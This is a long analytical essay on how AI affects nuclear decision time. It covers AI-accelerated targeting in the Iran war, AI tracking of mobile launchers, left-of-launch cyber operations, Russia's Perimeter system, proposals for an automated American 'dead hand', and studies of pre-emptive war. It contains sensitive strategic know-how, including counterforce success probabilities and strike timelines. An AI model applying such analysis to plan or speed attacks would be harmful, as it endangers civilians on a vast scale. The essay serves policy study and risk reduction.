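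Claims about the speed of each decision are harder to check. Cooper said that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The most concrete figure comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as a hundredfold cut in time, but the assessment that CSIS quotes is about staff numbers.

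Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its war is only indirect evidence of what a nuclear-armed country might face. American forces hit a target on average about every 86 seconds on the first day and about every four minutes over all 38 days. More than 2,000 of the targets belonged to Iran's command-and-control system, and the strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within 24 hours. A nuclear-armed government under such an attack would have to work out, between one report and the next, whether the enemy was trying to win a conventional war or destroy the government's ability to retaliate.

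An attack on conventional forces can look like an attack on nuclear forces because, as SIPRI points out, the two often share command posts, satellites and missiles. Russia's Iskander system, for example, launches missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An attacker may destroy a launcher to protect its troops, while the owner sees the loss of part of its nuclear force. SIPRI considers faster warfare most dangerous for countries that can launch within minutes, such as Russia and the United States. China and India usually store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover a mistake.

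### Who gets the minutes saved

One objection to this view is that people have more time for judgement if machines do the preparatory work faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before such tools existed, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software cut the collection time in a 100-minute job from 97 minutes to 10, an analyst could spend 90 minutes on analysis instead of 3 and still finish at the same time. Or the analyst could keep to 3 minutes of analysis, finish in 13 minutes and complete seven jobs in the time that one used to take.

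In Iran, American commanders seem to have chosen to do more jobs. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators had "exceedingly small" windows to review each target. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Maven has still gained users. It reportedly had over 20,000 in May 2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives a figure above 100,000 for September 2026.

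A leader under attack can't just choose to go slower, because the enemy decides when the next strike comes. Suppose the enemy strikes every six hours, and the leader's staff need four hours to work out what each strike has done and report it. That leaves the leader two hours to think. The table shows what happens if one side or both become four times faster.

| Who automates | Hours between enemy strikes | Hours to assess and report | Hours left to think |
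|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the leader's side | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Only the enemy | 1.5 | 4 | none (2.5 hours short) |
| Both sides | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The leader's side has more time if it automates, whatever the enemy does. The enemy faces the same choice, so both automate, and each leader ends up with half an hour instead of two hours. Schelling found a similar trap in warning systems. The table assumes that the enemy uses all its extra speed to strike more often. A government that wanted to leave time for talks could choose not to use all of it, but Cooper described the aim in Iran as deciding "faster than the enemy can react".

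The objection is much stronger once a ballistic missile is in the air, because the enemy's software can't make the missile fly faster. In Blair's timetable, a president has about ten minutes to decide how to respond to a land-based missile. If software cut three minutes from detection and assessment, the president would have about thirteen. An attacker could eliminate the extra time only by choosing a different weapon, such as a missile from a nearby submarine.

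### Finding hidden weapons

Many nuclear weapons, such as those on submarines and mobile launchers, are safe from a first strike only because the enemy doesn't know where they are. SIPRI expects AI to improve attacks on the other side's nuclear weapons and command system, known as counterforce, by helping to locate such targets. General Shanahan, quoted in The New Republic, calls continuous AI tracking of other countries' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing" because it could erode those countries' confidence that they can retaliate.

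AI helps most with the search. In 2022, a senior executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Software can scan them all and send people only the pictures that seem to show a launcher. But the attacker must then confirm that the launcher is not a decoy, follow it until a weapon arrives, and destroy it. Even if each of the four steps, including the search, works 90% of the time, all four will succeed only about 66% of the time.

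Iran's missiles were a hard test of this kind of targeting. In early April, American assessments estimated that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while the Israeli military thought only 20% to 25% were still operational (Israel Hayom, 2026). In May, a US official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran had kept about 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. Ynetnews' *Iran regained operational access to about 70% of missile launchers* relays a similar estimate from The New York Times. President Trump put the surviving missiles at 18% or 19%, and the White House rejected the higher figures. In November, a Hebrew-language Ynet report by Ben Ari (2026) cited a newer American estimate, from The Wall Street Journal, that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its prewar stock.

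Finding the sites was often not the main problem. Iran spread its launchers around the country, kept moving them, and kept many underground, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. American forces often sealed the tunnel entrances instead of destroying the sites, partly because they were short of bunker-busting bombs, and Iran later dug the entrances out. In Defense One's *'Everybody is going underground'* (2026), Cooper asks for new technology to hit buried targets.

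The digging also helps explain why the April estimates differ. Israel counted launchers trapped in tunnels as lost, while the United States counted them as intact. Both ways of counting matter in a nuclear crisis. A trapped missile cannot be launched on warning, but it can still deter an attack if its owner can dig it out and fire it a week later.

A nuclear attacker would have more powerful warheads than the bombs used in Iran, but would not have 38 days to use them. It would need to destroy almost everything before the other side could fire. The next table gives the chance that no launcher survives, for arsenals of different sizes, assuming each launcher's survival is independent of the others'.

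| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 50 launchers | 200 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost none |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers should expect ten to survive. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If the United States fired two interceptors at each of ten surviving missiles, about two missiles would still get through, even if every missile carried only one warhead and no decoys.

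Pimpale nevertheless thinks that AI could make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s, mainly by making weapons research and production much cheaper. In peacetime, most of an arsenal sits at known sites, including the garrisons of mobile launchers, so an attacker who struck without warning would have to find only a few submarines. Missiles fired from close to the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need 15 or more to assess the attack and order a response. To stop any surviving missiles, the attacker would need thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in space. The AI could arrive sooner than Pimpale assumes, but the attacker would still have to build and launch the interceptors. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes a similar forecast and accepts that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible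 today.

The specialist literature is more sceptical that new technology will make large arsenals vulnerable. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser 2025) introduces a set of articles on whether technologies such as small satellites, machine learning and cyber weapons will let major powers destroy each other's ability to retaliate. Glaser concludes that American prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining", whereas one would expect them to improve if AI were tipping the balance towards the attacker. SIPRI, citing Glaser, also expects important parts of the most advanced countries' arsenals to remain survivable in the near term. An attacker would still have to deal with submarines at sea, fields of hardened silos and several air bases at once.

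Pakistan and North Korea are more exposed. SIPRI includes them, with India, among the countries that rely on smaller and less varied forces, and a small force is easier to destroy completely. In the left-hand column of the table, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has a better-than-even chance of destroying all ten. If Pakistan's government feared an attack on the sites where it stores its warheads in peacetime, it would have reason to release them early in a crisis. A government with mobile missiles would similarly have reason to move them out of their garrison before an attack could catch them there, but the enemy's software would flag that kind of move as a threat.

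Fear of losing its nuclear weapons can also lead a government to change its plans. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that a country worried about its ability to retaliate may adopt launch on warning. A government that had planned to retaliate only after an attack would lose far more decision time by doing this than from any increase in the speed of conventional targeting, and it could make this change even if its fear was exaggerated. A government can also respond more slowly, by building more weapons. SIPRI thinks concern about American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

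Russia has already come under a limited attack of this kind. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine gives more weight to attacks from the air and mentions drones, but Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. Russia had thousands of other warheads, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a country with a few dozen would respond.

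### Disabling missiles before launch

The United States has plans that could give such countries more reason to worry. Its armed forces call operations that stop a missile before it is fired "left of launch", because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. The New Republic traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted cheaper ways to defend against missiles. The methods include cyberattack and sabotage, and The New Republic credits them with setting back North Korean missile tests during Barack Obama's presidency. A 2019 review by the first Trump administration went further by making attacks on enemy missiles part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and the protection of likely targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

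Golden Dome, the missile shield Trump announced in his second term, continues the policy. It is expected to cost $185 billion, with a first capability due in 2028 and the full system in 2035. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has said that left-of-launch counterattacks will be a core part of it. Russia and China objected in a joint statement that the project encourages the development of ways to destroy missiles and their supporting infrastructure before launch.

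Left-of-launch operations move the decision earlier for both sides. The attacker has to act on a forecast, because once a satellite detects a launch, it is too late to prevent it. The missiles' owner can't wait for a sensor report either, because a cyberattack gives off no heat and doesn't appear on radar. The owner might discover the attack only when a missile failed to fire. In a crisis, an ordinary computer fault could look like the start of a disarming attack, and a leader who believed it was one would want to use the remaining missiles while they still worked.

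It is unclear how much AI has added to these operations so far. The New Republic's evidence includes job advertisements for AI engineers at STRATCOM and contractors' descriptions of their products, which don't establish what the systems can do. Disabling a whole arsenal on a particular day is also much harder than spoiling occasional tests, so a cautious American planner might not rely on cyberattacks to do it. But North Korea's leaders can't count on that caution, and the United States can't easily reassure them, because revealing the limits of a secret cyberattack would help them defeat it.

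## The view that automation can give leaders more time

The case for automation is strongest for the minutes after a ballistic missile launch, when the enemy can't cancel out the time saved by using faster software of its own. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, argues that faster detection could give a president more time and better information to decide whether to respond immediately or ride out the attack. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear policy, wants AI "throughout our NC3 complex" (nuclear command, control and communications), but would reserve the first decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

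Software could save time by spotting launch preparations, combining sensor data after a launch, drafting options for the president and protecting communications. The president would get only some of the saved time to make a decision.

### Where the minutes would come from

Automation can save the most time before any missile is launched. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962, American intelligence photographed it loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba, shortly before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the crisis had ended. In the meantime, American military leaders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that warheads were already there.

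Software might have matched the two sets of pictures in hours. The warheads stayed in Cuba for weeks, so President Kennedy could have used all the time saved to think. The worry that early detection rushes leaders applies to more urgent news, such as a report that launchers have just left their garrison, which may call for a response within the hour.

Once missiles are in the air, automation can save time by combining satellite and radar data faster. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for software to do this. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the project, called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. The software would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and attach a confidence score to each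 alert. New data must appear on screen within five seconds, and preferably within two. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026), the software must also distinguish between objects that fly close together, even when the data are degraded. Proposals were due on 24 September. The request is for a prototype, which companies will first demonstrate on an unclassified test system.

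Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that in February the same office also requested cheap sensors that can track missiles and tell decoys from real threats, with a demonstration in orbit within two years. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use each object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Vaddi says that Congress has encouraged the use of AI to combine sensor and intelligence data, provided that it adds no risk to strategic forces.

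In Blair's timetable, three minutes pass between the satellite's detection of the launch and the warning teams' statement of confidence, so faster analysis can save at most three minutes. It does little to shorten the call to the president and advisers, and the radars still can't detect the missiles until they rise above the horizon. A president willing to decide on satellite data alone could therefore gain up to three minutes, while one who waits for radar confirmation would gain only seconds.

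Faster analysis can also expose a false alarm before anyone has to act on it. Agahi suggests comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and looking for odd patterns in the readings that point to a broken sensor. In the earlier model of a first strike, if a faster, accurate check cuts the chance of a real attack landing before the check is finished from 75% to 50%, the threshold for striking without the check rises from 76% to 82%.

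Using software to draft options would save the president much less time. The STRATCOM commander has about one minute to present them, so software could make the briefing clearer but hardly shorter. Vaddi suggests that AI might, for example, point out targets that other weapons have already destroyed or that matter little to the president's political aim. Such advice would be more useful in a war that lasted hours or days, when a president might have to decide repeatedly and staff could lose track of which targets were still standing.

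Protecting communications saves little time in sending an order, but it could remove the need to send one quickly, because a president who can still reach surviving weapons after an attack doesn't have to decide before it lands. AI that detects intruders in military networks would help with this, and it is the nuclear use of AI that Scharre and Depp described in 2026 as still being worked on. But it can't protect a command post from a warhead. O'Brien proposes older remedies for that, such as mobile command posts and restoring in-flight refueling for the president's aircraft, which could keep it aloft for extra hours.

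### The conditions that supporters attach

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, but only if people continue to use their own judgement. American policy already required a human "in the loop", but Depp and Scharre thought the Pentagon had not yet worked out what that person should do.

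One of their questions was whether to require agreement between two AI systems, built on different algorithms and trained on different data, much as the United States now looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor. Another was how software should word its findings. If it recognises a missile being fuelled, it could report "fueling", which describes what it has detected and might lead an analyst to look for more evidence, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion that may be wrong. They also asked whether officers should see the raw data behind a recommendation, and whether officers should take part in the analysis or only step in when the machine fails. They thought it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours and then catch its mistake.

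Soviet engineers, by contrast, trusted the algorithm more than the operator. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that early plans for the Soviet warning satellites included a visual channel that let an operator help judge the missile situation. The designers later removed it, arguing that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion. Removing the operator saves time, but it also removes the person Depp and Scharre rely on to notice that something is wrong.

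In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) of Chatham House, a London research institute, also says AI could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Messmer is mainly concerned about neural networks, which learn patterns from data and can give answers that nobody can fully explain or reproduce. Operators may not have the time or information to challenge such an answer. There is also little data from real nuclear crises to train these networks on, and a system that works in peacetime may misread a crisis.

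Meeting these conditions takes up some of the time saved. Suppose the software produces its assessment three minutes sooner, and officers then spend three minutes finding out how it reached that assessment. The leader gains no time, though the assessment may be better. If the officers skip that step, the leader gains three minutes but receives a warning that no one has examined.

Two years later, Scharre and Depp revisited their argument in a War on the Rocks interview, which CNAS also published as *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They reported modest progress on pledges of human control and said much work remained. The Pentagon's September request still leaves the degree of human control open. The alerts may go to an analyst who makes the decision, to a person who supervises the software, or directly into an automated process. The request covers space and missile threats in general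 and does not mention nuclear launch orders, but the warning a president receives could depend on the same kind of software.

### Perimeter, the Soviet backup

A government that cannot lengthen the decision window can instead try to guarantee retaliation even if its leaders never give the order. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system for this called Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand" in the West.

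Russian launch orders normally go through Kazbek, a computer system whose portable terminals are the "nuclear briefcases". Ryabikhin writes that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase, and that the missile forces need a code from at least two of them. An attack that killed two of the three could therefore block retaliation. Perimeter, which entered service in 1986, is the backup for that situation.

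The most detailed description of how the system works comes from a *Wired* article quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Somebody has to switch the system on in a crisis. It then uses seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it finds them, it checks whether the line to the General Staff still works. If the line works and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that officials are alive to give orders. If the line is dead, it gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker. According to Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, three officers are stationed there. They would fire small command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit the launch order to the remaining missiles.

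On this account, people still take the final step, but the sources disagree about how automatic Perimeter is. A retired Russian colonel quoted in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* and related posts claimed that the system makes the decision by itself. The blog also notes that others say the designers considered the automatic sensors but never fitted them. Official information is scarce. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, and in 2018 General Viktor Yesin, their former chief of staff, said it was working and had "even improved". Ryabikhin treats reports that Perimeter runs on AI as unconfirmed.

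Depp and Scharre explain that such a system could slow a decision down, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, described its purpose similarly. He told Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, that it took "unique responsibility" away from senior politicians and officers. His account is evidence of what the designers intended, not of how any Soviet leader behaved.

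Perimeter also addresses only half of the fear behind "use it or lose it", because it protects the order to fire but not the missiles. Yesin himself said that by the time the system acts, Russia would have few missiles left to launch. A leader who is afraid of losing the missiles in their silos still has a reason to launch on warning. Perimeter can remove the pressure to launch quickly only if enough submarines and mobile launchers survive to receive its signal.

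### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that the United States may need an automated system too. They feared that hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and stealthy cruise missiles would leave leaders even less time than ballistic missiles do, a problem they called "attack-time compression". They thought a president might have at most six minutes to decide.

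They considered three other options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that they had equally little time and might agree to arms control. The proposal that drew the attention was for the president to choose responses in advance and for AI to detect an attack, pick the matching response and order it. Unlike Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions, this system could fire based on its own assessment of missiles in flight.

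Five years later, they described the design in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. The president could switch the system to automatic in a crisis and tell the enemy it was on. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they did not.

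Blair's figures, including the ten minutes from the order to the last silo launch, make it possible to test what automatic mode would achieve.

| Attack | Flight time | Warning assessed | All silos fired | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | 30 min | minute 4 | minute 14 | 16 min |
| Nearby submarine's missile | 15 min | minute 4 | minute 14 | 1 min |
| Six-minute hypersonic cruise missile | 6 min | minute 4 | minute 14 | none (8 min short) |

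The machine would help little against a land-based missile, because the president already has time to decide. It could make the difference against a submarine's missile, but if the algorithms gave conflicting results, one minute would not be enough for a person to resolve the conflict. It would be too slow against a missile that arrives in six minutes. At five times the speed of sound, though, that missile covers only about 550 kilometres in that time, so from the sea it could hit Washington but not the silos in Montana or North Dakota. The danger in that case is that the president dies before giving an order, and a system that waited for an explosion would deal with that danger just as well.

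O'Brien disputed that the new weapons leave leaders less time. Russia's hypersonic glider, Avangard, is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, which gives leaders more warning, though a president who waited for ground radar might not benefit, because the glider flies lower and radar would detect it later. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle wartime data. An enemy would feed it false information beforehand and then destroy the satellites and communications it relied on. The system might then launch by mistake if it reacted to those losses, or miss the real attack if it ignored them.

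Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated data, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Lowther and McGiffin reply that existing sensors collect plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as recognising a missile's heat signature. Their point is fair for detecting a launch, since countries test missiles often, but this data doesn't help a machine judge whether a launch is the start of a war.

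Horowitz's broader objection is that a country with weapons that will survive an attack can accept losing some minutes, because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin point out that retaliation comes only after a first strike has landed. But their machine would fire before the warheads arrived without stopping them, so it could save lives only by deterring the attack. McGuire sees little need for such a machine in the United States, which trusts its officers to carry out a launch order. McGuire thinks Russia's leaders trust their officers less and so have more reason to automate.

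### Would an enemy believe an automated threat?

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, and handing the decision to a computer could make the threat more convincing. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea on members of the British public and members of Parliament (MPs).

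Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read that Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of this threat, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. The first survey stated outright that a computer would make the final decision. The later two omitted that sentence, which made an effect harder to find.

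The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| Sample | Expected Russia to carry out the threat | Support for crossing the line | Expected an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
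| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs either felt less sure of their estimate, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or thought giving way to one would be easier to justify. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the same researchers call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against building such a system.

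The surveys probably overstate what a real government could gain. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, but Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a government would not show its source code to an enemy and would have reason to bluff. This kind of automation also does not give anyone more time. Conventional military action triggers it, so a sensor that mistook a patrol for an attack could start a nuclear war before either government had time to talk.

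### Assured retaliation against the risk of a false alarm

An automated system could let a leader wait without risking the ability to retaliate. But the leader would have to accept that a false alarm might lead to a launch. RAND lists three ways an accidental nuclear war could start: Dead Hand falsely indicates an attack, an early-warning system makes an error, or a conventional war near Russia escalates.

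The size of that risk depends on what triggers the system. According to *Wired*, Perimeter requires signs of a nuclear explosion, a lost connection to the General Staff and an officer willing to fire, so a false report of missiles in flight would not be enough to launch. In automatic mode, the American version could act on such a report. Requiring several algorithms to agree would help if they failed in different ways, but algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistake.

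Suppose a president leaves the system on automatic for a 30-day crisis, and each day there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a false report gets past every algorithm. The chance of launching by mistake during the month is about 3%. If an officer had to approve the launch and caught nine false reports in ten, the chance would be about 0.3%. If the losses are again 70 for a war the president starts and 100 for one the enemy starts, automatic mode is worth using only if it lowers the chance of an enemy attack that month by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows the true daily chance of a false report getting through, so a government would have to rely on its beliefs about its own software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, can affect how much risk countries take with AI in nuclear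 systems.

The enemy would make a similar estimate, because a dead hand can deter only an enemy that knows about it. Assured retaliation makes a first strike less attractive, so the enemy would have to be more afraid before it attacked. But in Schelling's model, a known chance that one side will fire by mistake adds to the other side's fear. An enemy that thought the machine unreliable could end up closer to striking first, even though it had less to gain.

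## The view that policy and force posture set the pace

Some specialists think governments themselves create the need to respond to a missile warning within minutes, through their war plans, the alert level of their forces and where they base their weapons. On this view, leaders who can safely wait will do so, whatever their computers show. Optimists and pessimists about automation both tend to take the short deadline for granted.

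In Blair's timetable, the deadline exists because Russian warheads would destroy missile silos and command posts. If the United States had no missiles in silos and could rely on someone surviving to give the order, the same attack would leave hours or days for the decision. Software can save a few minutes before the deadline, but removing the deadline would require different forces or plans.

Governments have chosen different deadlines for deciding whether to launch. India and Pakistan are much closer together than Russia and the United States, but both have usually avoided such a short deadline in peacetime by storing their warheads away from their launchers.

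### Politics before technology

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), Caitlin Talmadge, a scholar of nuclear strategy, examines three Cold War cases to test whether new technology causes wars to escalate. Talmadge concludes that new technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely enough to cause it on its own.

One example is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that relied on massive nuclear retaliation. According to South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, NATO adopted it when the technology needed to carry it out was still rudimentary. By the time the technology had caught up, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation. If technology had been driving the threats, they should have grown as the technology improved.

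According to Grauer's *Article Review 137* (2020), Talmadge found that technology can still accelerate pressures to escalate that have political or military origins. This exception is important for decision time, because a leader with political reasons to escalate is in a safer position with a week to reconsider than with an hour. Talmadge's study deals with wars that have already begun, so it is weaker evidence about a missile warning in a crisis.

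Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, calls "use it or lose it" a false dilemma. A government in a crisis has many options besides suffering or launching a disarming attack, such as negotiating or moving its launchers, and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest and most destructive choice. This is a good objection to the slogan but a weaker one to the threshold model, which already includes the options of waiting and checking. A government also has fewer of these options when time is short. It can move its launchers in two days, but probably not in ten minutes.

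AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. Using nuclear weapons is a political decision, and leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand that decision to a machine or follow its advice blindly. AI is also less useful to armed forces in nuclear war, where most targets are large and chosen in advance, than in hunting moving targets. The essay cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which involved nuclear decisions, though a government might not advertise work that secret.

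This evidence is about who makes the decision, not how long that person has. The essay partly agrees with those who blame technology for shortening the time available. It states that hypersonic gliders, which can manoeuvre around sensors, cut the window from 15–30 minutes to under 10. O'Brien disputes that such weapons leave leaders less time. The essay proposes regulating the weapons, which would be a change of posture.

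A confident leader may also rely on AI without knowing it. Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could influence what leaders believe about a crisis, and that there may be no time to ask how it shaped the reports they receive.

### How often states strike first

If fear of attack easily pushed leaders into war, there should have been many pre-emptive wars. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked for them in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), a study of wars between states since 1816. He counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker feared it would soon be attacked, not because it hoped to gain something.

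The Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, notes that only three wars qualified. In 1914, Germany attacked as Russia mobilised its army. In 1950, China entered the Korean War as American-led forces approached its border. In 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt massed troops in Sinai. Each attacker also had other reasons to fight. For example, German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, and Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships.

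Reiter's explanation for the rarity of pre-emptive war was largely political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose support abroad, so leaders may accept the military disadvantage of going second. Hours before Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a pre-emptive air strike, partly for fear of losing American help.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* offers a more general explanation, that the advantage of striking first seldom exceeds the cost of war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and whichever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning it. If war costs each side 15, each expects 45 from striking first, so both do better with an even split. If it costs each side 5, each expects 55, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

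Other ways of counting give a much higher figure. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) examined 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with more than 1,000 battle casualties. Lindley's best estimate is that 29% of these wars, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. A preventive war responds to a threat that is still some way off. Lindley's method counts almost any attack by a state content with the existing order on one that wants to change it as pre-emptive or preventive. The databases did not record how imminent the threat was.

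The two results are compatible if most of Lindley's wars were preventive. Leaders can take months to decide on a preventive war, so such wars provide little evidence about haste. But Lindley also found that the attackers had, on average, less than half the power of their targets, and took this as a sign of desperation. A small nuclear power facing a much stronger enemy might be in a similar position.

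### Whether the count applies to nuclear crises

None of Reiter's three wars was between two countries with established nuclear arsenals. The much higher cost of nuclear war should make leaders even more reluctant to strike first. Reiter's *Introduction* (2025) to a later book gives this cost as the main reason states keep the freedom to back out and avoid commitments that could drag them into the wrong war. His *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), a chapter in the same book, concludes that no state has ever given a computer the power to start a war, and that Perimeter is no exception.

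The behaviour of nuclear-armed states in crises mostly supports this. Reiter writes in *Untied Hands* (2025) that crises "almost never escalate into inadvertent wars". CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American policymakers held off retaliating after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. However, those policymakers had time to think.

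Reiter's count also measures the share of wars that were pre-emptive, whereas a nuclear planner needs to know how often leaders who expect an imminent attack strike first. That depends on how many leaders since 1816 were convinced that an attack was days away, which the count doesn't include. If there were six, three pre-emptive wars would mean that half of them struck first, but if there were 300, only 1% did.

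It also doesn't include any launch on warning, because no war has started that way. A leader who launches on warning thinks the enemy has already attacked, so the political damage from looking like the aggressor, which is central to Reiter's explanation, matters much less. The expected losses from waiting are also different. Israel lost many soldiers by letting its enemies strike first in 1973, but it survived and won. A leader who expects hundreds of warheads may not believe that anything would be left to save after the attack.

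Wanting to avoid the wrong war doesn't guarantee that leaders will avoid it, either. In earlier work with Ryan Schildkraut, Lindley found that states that started wars won 73% of them in the 1800s but only 33% after 1945. Most of these wars were conventional, and leaders may take more care with nuclear ones. But the leaders who started these wars had far more than ten minutes to decide.

Crises can carry a serious risk of nuclear war even if no past crisis has led to one. Kroenig cites a database that lists 17 crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents during the Cold War, none of which led to nuclear war. If each had carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of getting through all 17 would still have been about 42%. If the risk had been 10%, the chance would have been about 17%. Some of the crises were probably much less dangerous than others, but the absence of nuclear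 war doesn't prove that the worst were safe.

### Riding out an attack

The strongest evidence that posture matters is that an American president can "ride out" an attack, as Pranay Vaddi puts it in ChinaTalk. That means waiting for the warheads to land, or for the alarm to prove false, and then deciding what to do with the surviving weapons.

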